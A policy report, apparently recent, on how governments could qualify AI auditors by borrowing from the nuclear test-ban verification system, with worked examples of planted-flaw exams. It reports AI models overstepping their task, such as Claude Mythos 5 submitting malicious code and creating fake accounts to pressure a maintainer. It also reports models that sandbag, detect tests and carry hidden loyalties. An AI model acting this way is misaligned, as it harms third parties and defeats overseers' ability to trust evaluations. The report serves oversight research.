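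*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a study that did include innocent models. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. A little extra training brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the innocent ones too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of deliberate underperformance would have wrongly accused some of them.

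These figures are weak evidence of how well METR or a government institute would do. AuditBench tested a cheap AI agent, and a stronger one would probably find more. But the models the agent examined were small by the standards of late 2026, and the most advanced ones may be better at hiding a flaw. The studies were designed to compare auditing methods, and no published scheme uses their scores to decide who may audit a model.

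### Joint tests by government institutes

An international network of government AI institutes has run three joint testing exercises, which are somewhat like sending the same sample to several laboratories. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Published | Subject | Led or conducted by |
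|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trial of joint testing on one model | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan and United Kingdom, with other members |
| July 2025 | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Nine participants, including the European Commission |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the first exercise a proof of concept for international testing. Three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given.

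The language exercise came closer to the work of an international auditor, who would have to judge the same model for several countries. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists institutes or government offices from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants, along with the three leaders and Australia. The participants found that the models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that this also varied with the type of harm. The AI programs that graded the answers did not all agree equally well with human reviewers.

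The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. If a model seems less safe in Swahili than in French, its safeguards may be weaker in Swahili, or a translator may have changed the meaning of the question, or the grading program may have misread the answer. Two competent institutes could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, and they would need human reviewers who speak both languages to find out why.

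Tests of agents are harder to standardize because an agent takes many steps and uses tools, so testers have to build an environment for it. In the third exercise, three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* states that the purpose was to align the participants' approaches. The institutes focused more on working out how to run such tests than on comparing the models.

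The exercises let institutes compare their methods before any treaty requires them to, much as the CTBTO's signatories do. But they were not proficiency tests, because nobody planted a known answer in the models or graded the institutes. If two institutes disagreed about a model, they could look for differences in their methods but could not check which one was right. The United States helped lead the first exercise, but it is not on the published lists of participants in the other two.

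## Which features could carry over to qualifying AI auditors

Governments could borrow most of the CTBTO's methods to qualify AI auditors, but few would work unchanged. Tests with known answers would probably work better for AI than for the test ban, because organizers can plant a real flaw in a model and give every auditor an identical copy. The biggest obstacles are that experts have not agreed on the signs of an unsafe model and that a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

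Several papers use the test ban as a precedent for AI agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) includes it among its cases, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the CTBTO's rules for on-site inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, refers to the test ban when discussing the right of states to monitor each other by satellite and other means of their own.

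The closest comparison is *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026). They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and proposed an AI inspectorate modelled on the chemical weapons organization, with lessons from the CTBTO. It would continuously monitor data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors if something looked wrong. They left how to staff it for later work, so the judgments in the table are inferences from the CTBTO's record, and nobody has tried them in practice.

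| CTBTO feature | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements agreed before testing | Required detection and false-alarm rates, with rules on access and security | With changes |
| Separate approval of tools and people | One test for audit software, another for the team that uses it | With changes |
| Authenticated data | Digital fingerprints of models, and signed logs | With changes |
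| Revalidation after a change | A new test after a new model architecture or audit tool | With changes |
| Recurring tests with known answers | Models with planted flaws | As it is |
| Roster of nominated experts | Auditors nominated by several governments | The roster does, with changes; admission without a graded test fails |
| Full-length exercises with separate teams | A mock audit lasting several weeks | As it is |
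| Scenarios with nothing to find | Models without a planted flaw | With changes |
| Rehearsed managed access | Practice negotiations over weights and trade secrets | With changes |

An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and foreign policy, calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". The same caution applies to the CTBTO's record, which can help governments design a good test for auditors but does not show that rival governments want one.

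### Requirements agreed in advance

Working Group B set the minimum requirements for monitoring stations in 1997, before the Secretariat certified any. A published standard is hard to lower for one favoured candidate. States could likewise decide, before any AI auditors take a test, what share of planted flaws a team must find and how many false alarms it may raise.

The AI requirements would also have to cover access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied its July 2026 incident, its researchers could read the models' full written reasoning and had the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. A team that passes a test with this much access has not shown that it could do the same work through an ordinary chat account. Each pass should therefore come with a statement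 of the team's access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar idea for the audits themselves, with AI Assurance Levels that define what auditors can and cannot conclude from each type. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. States could qualify a team for one level and require a harder test for the next. This would also help meet the paper's call for credible oversight of auditors.

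### Approving an auditor that is partly software

Working Group B's plan to certify equipment and analysts separately would suit AI auditing too. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models, using quick checks of whether a tool's output contained a clue to the planted flaw. Such checks would help auditors reject bad tools quickly, but only a full audit can show whether a team uses good tools well.

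Tools and people are harder to tell apart in an AI audit than at a monitoring station, because an AI agent may choose the questions and interpret the answers. It makes sense to treat such an agent as a member of the audit team and to retest the team if someone replaces the agent's underlying model.

States would also need a rule on whose models may do the auditing. UK AISI ran 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios on eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also served as the auditor. This did not necessarily distort the results, but a government might not accept an audit of an American company's model by another model from the same company. The organizers could repeat a sample of the scenarios with an auditing model from a different developer.

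### Proving which model the team audited

Stations sign their data so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed on the way to Vienna. AI auditors need similar proof that the model they tested is the one the company releases. The company could calculate a cryptographic hash of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. The auditors could then compare it with the hash of the released model. They would also need hashes of the model's standing instructions and safety filters, because a change to either can alter its behaviour.

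The *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, lists three goals for verifying international AI agreements: tracking AI chips, verifying that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certifying model evaluations.

Companies could also number and sign the transcripts of a model's use, as monitoring stations do with their data packages. An auditor could then tell whether any were missing, but would still have to find the important ones among hundreds of millions.

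As at a monitoring station, the weak point is what happens before signing. A dishonest company could calculate the hash of one model and run another. AI auditors would therefore need tamper-resistant hardware that signs the output where the model runs. Without it, they could vouch only for the files the company gave them.

### When a qualification should expire

The CTBTO revalidates a station after a significant change, not on a fixed schedule. This rule would be too loose for AI auditors, because their methods can stop working even when the auditors change nothing.

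UK AISI ran into this problem. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the July incident as a simulation to see what different models would do. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often to trust the results. Across the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the other six models. A team that had qualified on those six models could have kept its certificate even though its method no longer worked on the newest one.

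An auditor's qualification should therefore lapse after a fixed period, perhaps six months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so this would match the fastest cycle. Some events should also trigger an early retest:

- a developer introduces a new model architecture or training method
- the team adopts a new audit tool or loses key members
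- models start to recognize the team's tests much more often

Auditors who are allowed to read models' reasoning can measure how often the models recognize their tests. Developers would have to report a new architecture, since outsiders might not notice it. At the CTBTO, the people making a change decide whether it needs a review, but in AI auditing someone else should decide.

### Known answers and identical copies

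Proficiency tests carry over best, because organizers can send every team of AI auditors an identical model that will still be the same a year later, whereas the CTBTO's radioactive samples differ slightly and decay in transit.

The main difficulty is keeping the test secret. Once the organizers reveal the flaw, the auditors know it and cannot take the same test again. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models with the training data, which helps research but makes those models unsuitable for a future exam. The organizers would need new models for each round, and some rounds would be harder than others. They could correct for this by running one standard auditing agent on every new set. If the agent did much worse than last time, the set is probably harder and the organizers should lower the pass mark.

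The CTBTO's zeta test penalizes laboratories that report too little uncertainty. AI auditors could state the probability p that a model has a flaw, and the organizers could calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the model has the flaw and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better.

| Auditor's stated probability of a flaw | Score if the model is flawed | Score if the model is sound |
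|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An auditor who is 95 percent sure and wrong scores almost twice as badly as one who is 70 percent sure and wrong. This discourages auditors from sounding more certain than they are.

The organizers could also check the auditors' everyday work by asking a developer to slip a prepared model in among the ordinary ones.

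### Who would be on the roster

The CTBTO's roster is a good model for work that comes irregularly and needs many specialties. A similar roster could also make AI experts easier to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few of these engineers would take a permanent job as an inspector, but some might agree to a few weeks a year if they could keep their current jobs.

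Many of them would have a conflict of interest, however, because they would work for the companies under audit or for competitors. The test-ban treaty excludes citizens of the requesting and inspected states from an inspection team. An AI agreement could exclude employees and shareholders of the audited company and its direct rivals, but this would rule out many of the best-qualified people. The remaining candidates would come mostly from universities, non-profit groups and government institutes.

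The roster would also lack experts from some important countries. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya writes that the field of AI verification is tiny and that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification. China would be unlikely to trust a roster without Chinese auditors. Governments could train auditors from such countries, much as the CTBTO trains surrogate inspectors from many signatory states.

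International teams are especially valuable when one state accuses another. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that international bodies ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections in the same arms control data, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. The paper recommends that governments oversee AI companies directly at first while preparing an international inspectorate. Staff from the government institutes could then become the roster's first members.

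The CTBTO has no public pass mark for inspectors, and copying this for AI auditors would be a mistake. Being nominated should only make a candidate eligible to take the exam.

### A mock audit lasting several weeks

The CTBTO's page *On-Site Inspection Exercises* lists three aims: to test concepts and procedures, give people practice and try out equipment. A mock audit could do all of this with the same division of roles. A control team would prepare the model and keep the answer secret, a second team would play the company, a third would audit the model and evaluators would watch. It would cost far less than a field exercise because it wouldn't require shipping 150 tonnes of equipment to a desert.

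Exercises for AI auditors could also use more realistic evidence than nuclear inspection exercises do. Malcolm Coxhead, who took part in the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, told Arms Control Today that organizers are limited because "we can't let one off for real". Organizers of an AI exercise can plant a real flaw in a model, so the auditors' tools would have to detect it without any artificial data. The control team must keep a dangerous model off the internet and delete every copy afterwards.

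The teams in a mock audit would need to stay apart, because one careless message could give away the answer. In the Kazakhstan exercise, the inspectors and their hosts had separate zones in the camp and ate at different times. A mock audit would need separate offices, accounts and messaging channels for each team.

Rival governments may not trust each other to write the scenario. American and Russian specialists solved this problem in 1998 with two table-top exercises on test-ban inspections. Each side invented a hidden nuclear test for the other to find, and both succeeded. Two governments could do the same with AI models, each planting a flaw for the other's auditors to find. This might make the exercise too competitive, as it did in 1998, but neither side could complain that the other had written all the scenarios.

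### Models with nothing to find

The inspectors in Kazakhstan were right to find no proof of an explosion, but one such case in 18 years is little evidence of how often inspectors raise false alarms. Organizers of AI auditing exercises could include models without planted flaws in every round at almost no extra cost. They should give these models about as much additional training as the flawed ones, using harmless material. Otherwise auditors could pass by detecting that someone had altered a model, without finding out what the alteration did.

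Nobody can guarantee that a model is sound. The organizers know which flaws they planted, but not everything the original developer's training produced. If a team reports an unexpected flaw in a supposedly sound model, the flaw may be real, so an independent panel should try to reproduce it before anyone counts the report as a false alarm.

A clean result is also difficult to interpret. No number of clean tests can show that a model has no problems, although a single example can show that it has one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. UK AISI found no cases of research sabotage when it tested three Anthropic models, but acknowledged that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success. Qualified auditors should therefore report which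 flaws they looked for and how large a flaw they could have missed.

### Practising disputes over secrets

An AI company would want to protect its weights, training methods and customers' data. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. The CTBTO's experience suggests that audit teams should rehearse disputes over access, because a dispute over one restricted site took up almost the whole exercise in Kazakhstan.

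UK AISI and Anthropic have already used a form of managed access. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a few researchers at both organizations were able to analyse unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. For model weights, the auditors could write a program for the company to run on its own computers under their supervision, and receive only the result. This resembles the compromise over the restricted site in Kazakhstan, which was a flight to measure radiation.

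Such an arrangement is hard to set up. According to nacicankaya, moving confidential information into a secure facility is a key challenge, and both sides must also prevent physical access to sensitive components. A mock audit could show whether the procedures work before a company relies on them to protect real secrets.

The treaty limits restricted sites to 5 percent of a full-sized inspection area, but a similar limit would not work well for AI audits. A company allowed to withhold 5 percent of its training data could easily hide what mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some of their flaws with only 3,000 conversations, a tiny fraction of the material used to train a large model. An agreement could instead require the auditors to list each refusal of access and the conclusions it kept them from reaching.

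### No agreed sign of an unsafe model

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. For example, xenon-133 has the same half-life everywhere. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can search a model's internal workings for signs of danger, but according to the paper, these methods are too immature to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

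Two sensible tests of the same model can produce opposite results. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test in July and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi and colleagues later reran the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack. To the model's notes, they added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

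When given more of this information, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Auditors who only questioned the model might have passed it, though they would have failed it if they had watched it work.

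States could avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing on particular acts instead of a general idea of safety. The test-ban treaty similarly bans explosions rather than all weapons work. In the 100 scenarios, UK AISI counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Two of the eight models never did. Other auditors could repeat the count and compare their results.

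This answer works for acts that an auditor can provoke, but not for a hidden aim that a model has not yet acted on. The comparison with radioactive xenon fails in that case.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise a related objection. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so AI inspectors must judge whether a capability is dangerous. The test ban is a better comparison on this point than the chemical weapons treaty, because its inspectors also have to tell forbidden activity from innocent activity such as mine blasts, though they look only for nuclear explosions.

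### Fast change and private companies

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build, and that comparable AI institutions may take years or decades. AI capabilities will probably advance before such institutions are ready. But an exam for auditors is a much smaller project. It needs prepared models, secure computers and a few people who can keep a secret, so the organizers could change it every few months.

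The organizers would still struggle to keep up with the most advanced models, because outsiders cannot build such models. They could ask a developer to plant flaws in one of its latest models, but some of the developer's staff would know what the flaws were. Those employees would have to stay away from the auditors until the round was over, and the organizers could not use the model to test the developer's own auditors.

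AI auditors would often inspect companies, while the test-ban treaty deals with states. Arms control offers some precedent for inspecting companies. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent 13 years checking every truck that left a plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules, while American inspectors did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. But watching trucks reveals much less than reading a company's training records, so AI companies have more to lose and would probably resist more. Company lawyers and security staff should therefore help play the inspected side in exercises, since diplomats might not know which secrets a company would fight hardest to keep.

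### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a test site, a model can change its behaviour when inspectors arrive. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but also raised the possibility much more often that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting the test.

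Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do.

One answer is to build more realistic tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. That is encouraging, but the trouble with GPT-6 Astra later that year suggests that auditors will have to keep improving their scenarios as models improve.

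Auditors can also give good behaviour less weight if the model suspects a test, while still counting bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real targets that it wrongly stated were simulated, so a model that believes it is in a simulation can still cause harm.

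The best answer is to look for evidence from before the audit. An inspected state also knows that inspectors are coming and can behave well while they are there, so inspectors look for traces of what it did earlier. AI auditors could similarly examine logs of a model's ordinary work, including its work inside the company before release. The model may have treated that work as a test too, but the auditors' arrival cannot change what it has already done. Complete, signed logs are therefore especially valuable, although they do not exist for a model that nobody has used yet.

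### A worked example: approving the tools

All numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose five governments want to qualify a team of eight auditors to check AI models for hidden loyalty to a country. A model with this flaw might write less secure code for that country's rivals. The governments publish the pass marks before any team applies.

In the first stage, the organizers test the team's tools without the team. They run the team's detector, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's activations, on 80 models. They also check the software that records the auditors' work and the sealed environment where the auditors will run models.

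| Check (illustrative numbers) | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on 40 models with a hidden loyalty | At least 30 | 34 |
| Alarms on 40 models without one | At most 4 | 3 |
| Successful attempts to reach the internet from the sealed environment | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Missing log entries noticed after the organizers delete ten | 10 | 10 |

The tools pass. The detector found 85 percent of the flaws, but because the test included only 40 flawed models, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 94 percent. It also raised false alarms on 7.5 percent of the sound models.

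If 10 of 200 companies' models had a hidden loyalty, the detector would raise an alarm on eight or nine of them and on about 14 of the 190 without one, so more than 60 percent of its alarms would be false. Before acting on an alarm, a government would need to know whether the team can tell real alarms from false ones.

### A worked example: auditing two unfamiliar models

In the second stage, the team spends four weeks auditing each of two models it has never seen. Model A has a hidden loyalty, and the control team has trained it not to reveal this. Model B has had the same amount of harmless training. The organizers tell the auditors that neither, one or both may be flawed, because auditors who knew that exactly one was flawed could work out the second answer from the first.

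The detector flags both models. The auditors ask for Model A's training data, and the people playing the company refuse, citing trade secrets. After two days of negotiation, the company team agrees to run the auditors' search program on its own computers and hand over only the counts. The counts show unusually many coding examples written for the agencies of one country.

In the third week, the control team has the company replace Model A with an updated version without telling the auditors. The auditors notice that the hash has changed and repeat their main tests on the new version.

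The company has told Model B to avoid discussing one country's elections because of that country's election law. The model's refusals are innocent but look like political loyalty. The company team first declines to explain them, then shows the auditors an internal policy in a supervised room.

The auditors then give both models the same 400 coding tasks twice, once for agencies of the country they suspect the model of working against and once for other clients, changing nothing but the client.

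| Programs with a security fault (illustrative numbers) | Suspected target country | Other clients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 of 400 (15.5 percent) | 11 of 400 (2.75 percent) | 12.75 points |
| Model B | 13 of 400 (3.25 percent) | 11 of 400 (2.75 percent) | 0.5 points |

Chance would almost never produce a difference as large as Model A's. Model B's difference could easily be due to chance, but a test with 400 tasks per group can't rule out a small effect. The true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in the target country's favour to 3 points against it.

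The auditors report a 95 percent probability that Model A has a hidden loyalty and describe how it works. They give Model B a 10 percent probability and state how small an effect they could have missed. Their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.01, far better than the 0.25 they would get for answering 50 percent each time. The evaluators confirm that the control team gave no hints and that no secrets left the supervised room, and the team passes.

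### What the pass would establish

| Claim about the team | Does the pass support it? |
|---|---|
| Its tools meet the agreed standard on the kinds of model tested | Yes |
| It can find a hidden loyalty when it has this much access | Yes, but only from one case |
| It can investigate an alarm and clear a sound model | Yes, but only from one case |
| It can handle a dispute over secrets without a leak | Yes, against people playing a company |
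| It would find another kind of flaw | No |
| It would find the flaw in a model that recognizes tests | No, unless Model A did so |
| A real model that it clears is safe | No |

Luck is a serious problem with so few cases. A team that guessed whether each of two models was flawed would get both right one time in four, although it would probably fail to describe the flaw. Suppose the governments count only the verdicts, run five rounds with two models each, and pass a team that gets both right in at least four rounds. A team that guesses would pass less than 2 percent of the time. A team that is right about each model 90 percent of the time would get both right in 81 percent of rounds and pass about 76 percent of the time.

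But five eight-week rounds would take 40 weeks, and the models in the first round might be out of date by the last. The governments could instead measure the team's accuracy with dozens of searches lasting a day or two each, and use one long audit to test teamwork, security and negotiation. Short searches would favour flaws that are quick to find, so a few should run longer.

The certificate should name the kind of flaw, the size and type of the models, the access the team had and the date the qualification expires. A government that wanted the same team to examine a model for dangerous biological knowledge would then see that the team had not qualified for that work.

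## Qualifying auditors before a treaty is in force

Someone would have to issue such certificates, pay for the tests and decide who may take them. The test-ban signatories created a body for this kind of work less than two months after the treaty opened for signature, and gave it its own budget and legal powers. Scientists had already spent two decades trying out the methods. The body has operated for 30 years without the treaty being in force. Governments have run a few joint trials of AI testing but have not created a similar body.

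### Two decades of trials

In 1976, specialists from many countries began meeting in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how governments could share seismic data to monitor a test ban. Negotiations on the treaty did not start until 1994. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked at the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, describes three worldwide tests that the group ran.

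| Test | Date | What countries shared |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Mainly measurements taken from recordings, such as the arrival times of waves |
| Second | 1991 | The recordings as well |
| Third (GSETT-3) | 1995 to 2000 | Continuous data from some stations, and data on request from others |

GSETT-3 was a working prototype of the treaty's seismic network. Dozens of countries took part, and an experimental data centre in Arlington, Virginia, processed their data. The treaty's division of stations into primary and auxiliary follows GSETT-3's design. Diplomats negotiated the treaty while the test was running, so they could base its monitoring rules on an existing network.

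Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for its whole existence, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence. But the signatories evidently valued the work too, since in 1996 they instructed their new commission to take over GSETT-3 and turn it into the permanent system without interruption.

The group studied only seismic monitoring. Equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases had no comparable trial before the treaty, which may be one reason the Secretariat did not certify any of it until 2010.

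The joint exercises that government AI institutes began in 2024 resemble the group's early tests. But the institutes may have far less time than the 18 years the seismologists had before negotiations began.

### What Russian and American inspectors learned at Snezhinsk

The United States and Russia held their two table-top exercises from 19 to 24 October 1998 in Snezhinsk, a Russian town with a nuclear weapons laboratory. Neither country had ratified the treaty at the time. The exercises covered at most the first 25 days of an inspection and left out most of the logistics and disputes over access, so the teams could focus on where to search and how to interpret the data.

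In the Russian scenario, the accused state blamed a magnitude 4.0 event on a chemical explosion at an open-cast mine. The American inspectors started with places that looked interesting on the map, including a radioactive waste store, where they detected caesium. Their seismometers recorded 84 events in two days, but only one appeared at more than one station. The Russian organizers had added noise from local machinery. The Americans then ignored anything that only one station had recorded and used the remaining events to find the hidden test.

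In the American scenario, the accused state said that workers at a coal mine had accidentally set off all their explosives at once. The Russian inspectors searched the whole area from the air and placed 30 seismic stations in a grid, four kilometres apart. The stations detected aftershocks immediately but were too far apart to locate them well. The team kept monitoring and detected argon-37 after about 21 days.

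Two evaluators from each country concluded that both strategies had advantages. The exercises in Snezhinsk also showed that the two sides understood the treaty differently. The American team tried to spread short flights over many days, but a Russian evaluator said no country would allow that. The states had still not solved the problem ten years later, when the people playing Arcania in Kazakhstan argued that they had to permit only one overflight.

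A similar exercise on AI models might show, for example, that the two sides disagree about whether a right to inspect training data includes a right to copy it.

### A mandate, a budget and permission to work

To have the verification system ready at entry into force, the signatories needed an organization that could hire staff and sign contracts. Their resolution of 19 November 1996, which the CTBTO has published, gave the Preparatory Commission the legal standing of an international organization. It also set these rules:

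| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | All signatories, in proportions based on the UN's scale of contributions |
| What if a state does not pay? | It loses its vote after 365 days, unless the Commission accepts that the cause was beyond its control |
| How does the Commission decide? | By consensus if possible; otherwise, after a 24-hour delay, by a two-thirds majority on matters of substance |
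| Who can work for the Secretariat? | Only citizens of signatory states |
| When does the Commission end? | After the first conference of the treaty's member states, when the permanent organization takes over its assets and obligations |

Even with these rules, the Commission started slowly. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reports that more than 100 states attended the first session in November 1996. They had planned to approve four months of work and a start-up budget of up to $4 million, but adjourned without making any substantive decisions. By 7 March 1997, 142 states had signed the treaty, according to the CTBTO (1997), and the staff started work ten days later.

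The budget has grown much larger since then, reaching $81.5 million plus €57.8 million for 2025. The signatories kept the total at the same level for 2026. The Auditor-General of Kenya audits the accounts for 2026 and 2027.

The CTBTO also needs permission to work in the countries that host its stations. It negotiates agreements that exempt it from taxes and customs duties and give it legal immunities. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement, but only 42 of these agreements are in force. The network still operates without one in the other 47 states. Since only 30 facilities in the whole network lack certification, at least 17 of those states must host a certified one. The main effect of the missing agreements is probably delay, for example when spare parts are stuck in customs.

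### What the signatories gained by starting early

When North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in 2006, less than half of the monitoring network was in place. Analysts could still narrow the location to an area of 880 square kilometres, with 90 percent confidence. Inspectors could have searched all of it under the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres. For the sixth test, in 2017, the area was 109 square kilometres, and 134 stations detected the explosion, compared with 22 in 2006. The larger network helped, as did the larger explosion, which produced about 100 times as much ground motion.

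The network is also useful to states that do not worry much about nuclear tests. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreed with the CTBTO to use its data for tsunami warnings. When the Argentine submarine San Juan disappeared in 2017, analysts estimated its position from sounds recorded at stations about 6,000 and 7,700 kilometres away. Searchers found the wreck a year later, less than 20 kilometres from that position. Governments are more likely to keep paying for a system that helps them every year than for one that is useful only after a violation.

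Starting early also gave governments their own experts. When Norway's parliament agreed to ratification in 1999, it said the country should act as if the treaty were in force. NORSAR therefore assesses suspicious events for the Norwegian government and provides details that the Secretariat has no mandate to give, according to Ringdal and colleagues.

### What they could not gain

Until the treaty is in force, inspectors cannot check American accusations of very small nuclear tests by China and Russia. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), director Daryl Kimball warns that such tests at old test sites might go undetected without inspections.

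Kimball favours voluntary checks until the treaty is in force. Experts from non-governmental groups suggested these in 2005, but some states dismissed the idea as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's subcritical experiments. These experiments use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The three countries could do this without the treaty, but each could refuse a visit at any time.

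States were still negotiating the inspection manual in 2025, while the Secretariat kept the version for Namibia unchanged so that people could train with it. That November, ten experts from eight states systematically compared the Secretariat's inspection documents with the draft manual for the first time. Practising with a fixed version is sensible, but a state facing a real inspection could still reject any rule it had never accepted.

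### When large states withdraw or stop paying

In 2001 the Bush administration stopped taking part in the preparations for inspections, though the United States continued to support the monitoring stations. American experts therefore missed the exercise in Kazakhstan and years of discussion of the manual before the United States returned to the inspection work in 2009, under President Obama.

The United States also fell behind on its contributions. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the country owed $38 million and had just lost its vote. It was responsible for almost a quarter of a budget of about $100 million, and officials in Vienna feared that other countries would copy it. The penalty in the 1996 resolution had not made the United States pay on time.

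Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 had less effect on daily work, because Russia remained a signatory. A few months later, the CTBTO invited bids to move the seismic station at Norilsk. A preparatory body that includes states outside the treaty can keep working after such a political setback.

Funding has become a problem again. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected 84.3 percent of that year's dollar contributions and 83.5 percent of its euro contributions, down from 95.4 and 93.4 percent a year earlier. If states owed the full budget, about $12.8 million and €9.5 million remained unpaid.

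CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that 94 states had paid in full by 26 July 2026. The United States and Russia were not among them, and China had paid only part of its share. This does not show that any of them refused, since they may have paid later in the year. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems were threatening the monitoring work.

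Some Americans want their government to attach conditions to its money. An article from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls for goals and clear measures of performance. It also objects that the United States pays to run its own stations while subsidizing those of other countries. Measuring performance is reasonable, but the objection about cost leaves out the data that stations abroad can collect and American stations cannot.

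A treaty in force would not solve the funding problem. The chemical weapons organization's treaty has been in force since 1997, but Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organization is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. The organization may have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

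### What a body for AI auditors would need

The test-ban signatories created their organization with a short resolution, and governments could create an AI counterpart the same way. They would have to define its task more narrowly, because they have no finished treaty to prepare for. The body could test whether auditors can find one or two agreed flaws in a model, such as a hidden loyalty to a country. It should have no power to block a model's release, so that governments could join without accepting any limits on AI.

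The body would also need contracts with AI developers, covering access to models, secrecy and who pays for any damage. It could start with the developers willing to sign, since the CTBTO runs stations in many states without a formal agreement in force.

**Funding.** If a member that provides 22 percent of the money stops paying, a body without savings can cover only about nine months of a year's work. Limiting each member's share to 10 percent would raise this to almost eleven months, but that requires at least ten members. Five founding governments would do better to build a reserve as large as the biggest annual contribution. Companies could also pay, if the money went into a common fund and no company chose or paid its own examiner.

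**A neutral home.** The body could begin at an existing government institute and move later, as GSETT-3 relied on a data centre in Virginia before one in Vienna took over. The host government must not be able to see the answers, so the organizers could encrypt the test models and divide the key among several governments, so that none could open them alone before a round began.

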